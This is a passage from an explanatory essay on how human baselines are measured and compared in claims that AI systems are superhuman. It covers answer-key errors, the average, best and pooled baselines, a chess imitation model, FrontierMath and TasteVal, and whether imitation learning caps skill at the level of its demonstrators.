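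Together, the two studies undermined the claim of parity with professional translators. They did not show that the original raters misjudged what they saw, since people reading one sentence at a time may well find the machine and human translations equally good.

### When people write the answer key

ImageNet's labels and the reference transcripts were also the work of people, so a system loses a point wherever it is right and the key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on a share e of the questions. A system that is always right then scores

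1 − e

and anyone who reproduces the key's mistakes can score more than that.

For ImageNet, e is not small. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, although they had also revised some category definitions. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category. A perfect system with one guess per photograph would therefore score at most about 88% on the old key.

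A person who makes the key's mistake on half of the mislabelled photographs and gets another 4% of all photographs wrong would match the key on 6% + 84% = 90% of the photographs. This person would outscore the perfect system despite being wrong about one photograph in ten.

A system can outscore an individual labeller by being more consistent, but it cannot outscore the group that wrote the answer key, because the group's answers are correct by definition. The score doesn't show whether a system understands the photographs better or has learned the group's habits. On the new labels, the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet's labels rose by up to 1.2%, while that of general models that handle both text and images rose by 5–6%. Part of the rise comes from a more lenient scoring rule that accepts any valid label. The models trained on ImageNet's labels may have gained less because they had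 learned some of the old key's mistakes.

Label errors are a bigger problem in tests made of difficult questions. Suppose 3% of 1,000 photographs are mislabelled, and a good model gets 5% of the rest wrong. It appears to fail on all 30 mislabelled photographs and about 49 others, so a harder test built from these failures will have 38% of its labels wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a test of difficult images, are mislabelled. Part of that estimate relies on a single volunteer, who found 28% of the photographs they checked unclear. A low score on such a test is weak evidence that a system is worse than people.

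Conversational speech has the same problem. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that conversational speech has no objective truth outside human transcription, unlike speech read from a script. When very careful transcribers disagree, 95% of the differences are judgment calls about features such as hesitations, contractions and unclear words, according to a study cited in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019). Careful transcribers differ on roughly 4% of words. Below that level, a lower error rate may only mean that a system follows the reference transcriber's conventions more closely.

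### Judging the answers afresh

Researchers can fix this by asking several qualified judges which answers are correct, without telling them which came from a person and which from the system, instead of treating the original answer key as the truth. The judges can then decide that the system was right and the original labeller wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an earlier study of this type, in which five experts reviewed both human and model answers for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

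Having people judge every item again takes a lot of work, but shortcuts can preserve errors in the original labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected labels proposed by several models and asked five people about each set of proposals. To save work, it kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 photographs to check. If the models had all learned the same mistake from the training labels, it would have stayed in the answer key.

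Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier case study of difficult photographs on which OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained annotators gave different answers. When the annotators looked again, they accepted the model's answer, or added it to their own, in about half the cases. GPT-4o would have been wrong on all of these photographs if scored against the annotators' first answers, but it was right on about half when scored against their second. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators may have deferred to the model too readily, so judges should not know which answer came from a machine.

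Fresh judgments work only when the judges can recognise a correct answer. Questions beyond their ability need evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. Similarly, a tissue sample could be used to check a tumour diagnosis made from a scan, and a script could be used to check a transcript of speech read aloud. Such tests can show that a system surpasses everyone who labelled the data.

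### What reviews of human baselines found

The same weaknesses turn up in many other comparisons. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks on which the best systems of the time outscored people in six. These four tasks show how much the human scores differed in origin:

| Task | Questions people answered | How the human score was calculated | Humans | Best system |
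|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 100, or 3% of the test | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Questions on a paragraph (MultiRC) | All 166 | Majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |

The systems answered every question in each test, so on most tasks the humans and the systems were not scored on the same set of questions. Small samples also make the human scores imprecise. With 100 questions, a score of 89% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points on BoolQ could easily be due to chance.

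The human scores also mix two baselines. The WiC score is the average person's, while the scores for the other three tasks come from a majority vote, which is usually more accurate. People still won on WiC despite the less favourable method.

Low motivation probably reduced some of the human scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and nobody reported the pay for MultiRC. People got 18.2% of MultiRC wrong, which is surprisingly high for questions with two possible answers. Errors in the answer key may be part of the reason. In one example, it marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Skill would not help a person there, but a system might learn patterns in how the labellers worked.

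Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance at understanding language, but that they could not claim the opposite either, because nobody had measured people properly. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the conclusion about systems is out of date, but their criticism of how researchers measured people still applies to the old scores.

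Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, applied a checklist to 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI. The problems included samples too small to give a precise score, claims about "experts" or the "human average" without a definition of who those people were, shortened tests for humans, and weak incentives for them to do well.

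Reporting of human evaluations did not improve much on its own. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of 2023–2025 papers on generating longer texts, found that researchers often left out basic facts about their human evaluations. The reviewers counted a fact as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, so the true gaps are probably larger.

### A standard for reporting

One attempt to fix this is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, AI companies and other organisations. Three of its 28 criteria concern human baselines. A company that reports one should state:

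- how many people took part, their qualifications, and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, the uncertainty in those scores, and any difference between their test and the model's;
- how much time they had, what resources they could use, and what motivated them to do well.

If there is no human baseline, the company should explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM assesses only whether a report gives readers this information, so a badly designed comparison can still meet the standard if the company describes it fully. In this field, a weak baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because unmotivated experts are easy to beat.

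Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on three models from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

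But on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to choose only one. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the version the experts took, though the questions differed slightly. The experts would presumably have scored higher on the single-answer version too, so the published numbers probably exaggerate how well Gemini did against them.

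## How one result can confirm or refute the ceiling

A system's score can lie above one human baseline and below another, so two people can cite the same correct numbers and reach opposite conclusions about the ceiling. Better measurements of people would not end this dispute. The disagreement follows a pattern, because some baselines are always at least as high as others.

### The order of the baselines

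Take one group of people who answer one set of questions under the same conditions. As before, sᵢ(x) is person i's score on question x, and E is the average over questions. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ E[sᵢ(x)] ≤ maxᵢ E[sᵢ(x)] ≤ E[maxᵢ sᵢ(x)]

From left to right, these are the average member's score, the best member's score and the pooled score. The average cannot exceed the best member's score, because a mean cannot exceed its largest term. The best member's score cannot exceed the pooled score, because on every question the group's best result is at least as good as that member's.

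In the five-person test, the baselines were 63% for the average, 75% for the best person and 99.4% for the pool. A system that scored 70% would beat only the average, and one that scored 80% would beat the best person but not the pool.

For a fixed group, raising the baseline can turn a refutation of the ceiling claim into a confirmation, but never the reverse. Someone who thinks an imitator cannot beat its average demonstrator must also think it cannot beat the best one or the whole pool. The claim is boldest when the ceiling is the average and most cautious when it is the pool. A system that beats the pool refutes every version of the claim, while one that beats only the average refutes only the boldest one.

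Three of Cunningham's four senses of "superhuman" have the same order, expressed as errors. The weak sense corresponds to the average person and the super-strong sense to the pool. Between them is the strong sense, in which the computer's error has to be no larger than that of the best single person:

E[(a − c)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]

His medium sense, which uses the average of everyone's answers, can set a higher or lower bar than the strong one. A majority vote can likewise score above or below the best person. Five people who are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors would score 83.7% by majority vote. In the five-person test, however, the majority scored 73.4% and the best person 75%.

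The best living expert scores at least as high as the best demonstrator if that demonstrator is still alive and both work under the same conditions. But her score can be higher or lower than the pool's. In the five-person test, she scored 90% and the pool scored 99.4%. If the four weaker people had solved only questions that the strongest also solved, the pool would have scored 75%, less than she did.

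None of this holds when the scores come from different people or different questions. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the two people who tried the private puzzles averaged 97.5%. The online volunteers who tried the public puzzles, about ten per puzzle, had a lower pooled score of 95.8% on their first attempts.

Changing the time or tools can also change the order. Suppose the four weaker people in the five-person test would each score 80% with an hour and a good library, and the fifth would score 85%. Their average would be 81%, higher than the 75% that the best of them scored with a minute per question. Extra time for the people alone can only raise the baseline if they use it sensibly, but extra time for both the people and the AI can change the verdict in either direction. In RE-Bench, the AI agents were ahead after two hours and the experts were ahead after 32, whereas in TasteVal, Claude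 Opus 5.5 stayed ahead at every time budget from 10 to 40 hours.

### One chess model against every baseline

The chess model that learned only from players rated up to 1000 is unusually easy to compare with people. It was trained only to imitate, its best demonstrator's approximate rating is known, and its own rating is on the scale that Lichess uses for human players. At a temperature near zero, it reached a rating of 1450 to 1500.

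It clearly beat the average demonstrator, whose rating must have been below 1000. It also beat the best demonstrator by 450 points or more.

Nobody has compared the model with the pooled baseline, but by a rough estimate from the paper's numbers, it would almost certainly lose. A position counts as solved if a player finds the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranks first. At a temperature of 1, where the model should play much like its demonstrators, Zhang and colleagues found that it chose this move 22.6% of the time. If ten such players chose independently, at least one of them would find the move in about 92% of positions. This figure is too high, since beginners miss some moves for the same reasons, but even half of it would be well above the 29.6% that the model managed at a low temperature.

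The best living player is much further away. *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a post on a chess programming forum, lists a Lichess rating of 3206 in blitz, a fast form of the game, for the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. The highest rating on a Lichess leaderboard from around mid-2024 was 3281. By the usual rating formula, a player 1,700 points below Carlsen would score about one point in 18,000 games. The formula is only a rough guide for a gap this large, and Lichess rates players separately at each speed of play, but neither problem could change the conclusion.

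The same forum post gives Carlsen a rating of 2856 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Subtracting the model's Lichess rating from that number would make the gap look 350 points smaller than it is, because the two ratings use different scales.

There is no matched test. Researchers would have to choose which conditions to equalise, and the choice could decide the result. Giving the demonstrators an hour per game would probably raise the baseline. But the model played from the written record of the moves, without seeing the board. Few players rated below 1000 could keep a whole position in their heads, so the baseline would probably fall sharply if they had to play the same way.

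The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature, so it failed the best-demonstrator test. It probably passed the weaker average-demonstrator test, since its average demonstrator must have been rated below 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 played about as well but passed the best-demonstrator test because it learned from weaker players.

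A rating of 1500 is also about average for Lichess players as a whole. One could accurately report that the model with a cap of 1000 beats everyone it learned from, that it plays like a typical amateur, or that it would lose almost every game to a grandmaster.

### The verdicts side by side

Nobody has established whether the training data included work by the participants in the FrontierMath competition and TasteVal. Those participants are therefore not known to be demonstrators and can only stand in for the average or best demonstrator.

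In the competition, o4-mini solved five problems, the best teams solved about six, and all the teams together solved eight. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini in a preliminary test, so pooling the two models would still have given five.

TasteVal's baseline is harder to classify. Jaffe and Sherburn call it the best expert, but it is a pooled baseline, because a different person can set it on each task. Each pool has about three people. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. By the ordering argument, a system that beats the best of three attempts on a task also beats their average, so Claude Opus 5.5 also beat the average expert, and no separate measurement is needed to show it.

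| Baseline | Chess model, cap 1000 | Chess model, cap 1500 | o4-mini, FrontierMath competition | Claude Opus 5.5, TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrator | Above | Probably above | Untested (above the average team) | Untested (above the average expert) |
| Best demonstrator | Above | Not above | Untested (below the best team) | Untested |
| Pooled baseline | Untested, almost certainly below | Untested, almost certainly below | Below eight teams | Above about three experts per task |
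| Best living expert | Far below | Far below | Untested | Untested |
| Matched expert | Untested | Untested | Untested | Above, with equal compute |

Eleven of the twenty cells are untested. Most of the missing comparisons are with the demonstrators and the best living expert, the two baselines people mention most when arguing about the ceiling.

The competition did not match the teams and the model on time or incentives. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. The teams were also competing for points, earning two for a research-level problem, one for an easier problem, and a bonus point for each field in which they solved anything. A team that spent its afternoon on a few hard problems could score well and still lower the average number solved.

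### Moving the baseline after the result

Someone who wants to defend the ceiling can raise the baseline whenever a system passes one. The chess model beat its demonstrators, but they were weak players. A mathematics model beat the average team, but not the teams' pooled results. If a system solves an open problem, the defender can reply that few people had tried it.

Each reply may be true, but each also narrows the original claim. The chess result contradicts the claim that an imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator, but not the claim that an imitator cannot beat the best living player. A defender who moves from the first claim to the second has conceded the bolder one and should say so.

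Critics of the ceiling can do the opposite and cite a low baseline as if it were a high one. Cunningham's post has a table of the years in which computers matched "the best human" at various tasks, including 2015 for ImageNet and 2023 for the MATH problems. But the 2015 ImageNet result was close to a tie with one practised annotator, and the post reports 84% for the best model on MATH against 90% for an olympiad medallist. The table alone therefore makes both results look stronger than they were.

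One writer can sometimes reasonably reach both verdicts. Epoch AI's article concludes that AI systems were not yet unambiguously superhuman on FrontierMath in 2025. A footnote adds that they were very likely superhuman on the full benchmark if the aim is not specifically to compare reasoning. The full benchmark covers more fields than any one person knows, which favors AI systems, and the competition had deliberately removed most of that advantage. Later models have made the first conclusion out of date, but the distinction between reasoning and breadth of knowledge still applies.

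### What each baseline is good for

A researcher who wants to know whether imitation can produce skill beyond that in the training data needs to compare the model with the average and best demonstrators, however weak they are. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the chess model would have no chance against Carlsen.

An employer who wants to know whether a system can do someone's job needs to compare it with a matched expert, probably at equal cost. By this standard, a system can be useful long before it is as good as the expert. Suppose a model needs 80 hours of computing to reach a result that an expert reaches with 40. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the extra computing costs $100, while an expert's pay for a typical attempt is about $8,000. The model would lose a comparison at equal compute but still be far cheaper, as long as it could reach the same result.

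A hospital that wants to replace a panel of specialists needs a baseline closer to the pooled one. It also has to decide how the panel would settle on an answer, because a real panel has no answer key showing which member is right.

Silver and Sutton care most about whether AI can produce new knowledge, and that question calls for the highest standard. Beating an expert on a familiar type of task is not enough. TasteVal's novelty check is a rare attempt to test for new knowledge directly. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the tested models' final solutions into four classes. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments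 from the strongest tenth of the runs.

The experts also failed this test. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented, so the result cannot support a ceiling that limits the models but not people. Forty hours of computing on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a solution.

### Looking for a plateau

The shape of a trend depends less on which people serve as the baseline than a verdict on whether a single model surpasses them does. If human level were a real ceiling, models' scores should level off as they approached it. A stronger expert would lower every model's compute multiplier, but any plateau would still be visible.

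TasteVal's compute multiplier shows no sign of a ceiling. It was 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.29 for Opus 5.0 and 2.30 for Opus 5.5, so progress did not slow as the models passed the experts' level. When Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models, their median estimate of the recent doubling time rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 months.

The results look different on the performance multiplier, which compares final scores. The same three models scored between 1.01 and 1.14, as did GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the strongest models are bunched just above the best expert. This could be a plateau at the ceiling, but it is also compatible with steady growth, because these models came out within months of each other. At the long-run rate of a doubling every 14.6 months, scores would rise by only about 15% in three months, which is less than the uncertainty in each model's score. Scores from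 later models are needed to tell whether growth has stopped.

### Baselines inside definitions

Some definitions of advanced AI contain a human baseline, so any forecast that uses such a definition depends on that baseline. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one at least the 90th and a "virtuoso" at least the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

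A system's place on the scale doesn't depend on whom it learned from. If Lichess players are the skilled adults, and their ratings are spread evenly around 1500, the chess model with a cap of 1000 is roughly at the 50th percentile. That makes it only competent, even though it surpassed all its demonstrators. If only tournament players counted as skilled, it would rank lower.

There is a simple link between percentiles and the best demonstrator. If N people are drawn at random from a profession, the best of them is on average at the

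N / (N + 1)

point of the whole profession. The best of nine people is therefore at about the 90th percentile, and the best of 99 at about the 99th. Beating the best of nine typical professionals is comparable to reaching the "expert" level. The link breaks when the demonstrators are not typical, as with chess players chosen for their low ratings.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of experts and forecasters defined AGI more strictly than the DeepMind scale of Morris and colleagues. The survey's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the DeepMind scale requires a given level of performance on most cognitive tasks. A system at the 99th percentile in every such occupation except one, where it was at the 85th, would fail the survey's definition but could still count as an expert AGI on the DeepMind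 scale. A person could therefore expect expert-level AGI soon and AGI in the survey's sense much later, without contradiction.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

These definitions also leave out how a system was trained, but the ceiling claim depends on it. The chess models learned only by imitation. The developers of o4-mini and Claude Opus 5.5 trained them further by reinforcement learning, as is now usual, including on tasks where a program can check the result. Even if Opus 5.5 passed every baseline in the table, that would not show that imitation, even combined with selection, can pass them.

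Silver and Sutton's claim is about imitation "in isolation", so the TasteVal result does not contradict it. They could count the result as support, since they predict that systems that learn from experience will go further. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models directly to design experiments, and that this skill may be a by-product of general progress. But a good deal of the general progress in recent models also comes from reinforcement learning.

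Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a model falls short of a baseline after both kinds of training, a version trained only to imitate would probably fall short too, unless the later training did harm. So o4-mini's failure to match the pooled teams is some evidence about what imitation could do in 2025, but we can learn little about imitation from Opus 5.5's success.

The amount of human data used in training does not show how much it contributed. Human proofs made up only about 0.1% of AlphaProof's data, for example, but they may still have been essential, because a system that cannot prove anything gets no reward to learn from. To find out, researchers would have to train one version without the human proofs and another without the reinforcement learning.

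DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish, and Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. The ceiling claim does not apply to AlphaZero because it had no human demonstrators. Reinforcement learning also does not explain the whole gap between AlphaZero and a chess model rated 1500, because AlphaZero searched through many possible continuations before each move.

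### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could start from one imitator and build four systems:

1. the imitator at a low temperature;
2. the imitator with best-of-N selection by a checker;
3. the imitator after reinforcement learning with the same checker, giving one answer per question;
4. the reinforcement-trained system with best-of-N selection.

All four would answer the same questions and face the same human baselines, and the comparison would count the computing used in both training and answering. If the imitator with a checker passed a baseline, imitation and selection would be enough to pass it. If only the reinforcement-trained systems passed, and the imitator's total levelled off as N grew, the extra training would have contributed something that selection could not.

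Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that an imitator does better at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature improved the results of pretrained language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. But the study compared the models with themselves at higher temperatures, so it shows that noise reduction works on text, not that it lifts a model above people.

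A levelling-off is hard to establish by sampling alone, because a rare solution may take more draws than anyone can run. Researchers can also calculate the probability that the original imitator would have written a solution that the reinforcement-trained system found. If the solution is 1,000 tokens long and the imitator gives each token a probability of 99% on average (as a geometric mean), the whole solution has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. It would turn up at least once in 50,000 draws about 88% of the time. At 95% per token, the probability is about 1 in 2 × 10²², too low for any feasible number of draws. The calculation covers only one wording, and the imitator might reach the same idea in other words. The true chance is therefore higher, and a very low figure is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the imitator could not have found the solution.

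The checker must not supply the skill. A program that verifies proofs can only accept or reject them, but a chess engine that picks the best of 100 proposed moves adds its own chess skill. Zhang and colleagues could measure this effect with their existing data, because Stockfish rated 100 of their model's moves in every position. They used the average of these ratings. The best of the 100 would show how strong a weak imitator and a strong checker can be together, but much of that strength would come from Stockfish.

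The imitator's training data must also come from people. Web text from recent years includes many answers written by chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, so an imitator of that text might pass a baseline by copying another machine. Text from before late 2022 largely avoids this problem. With games by players below a rating cap, researchers also know roughly how good the demonstrators were.
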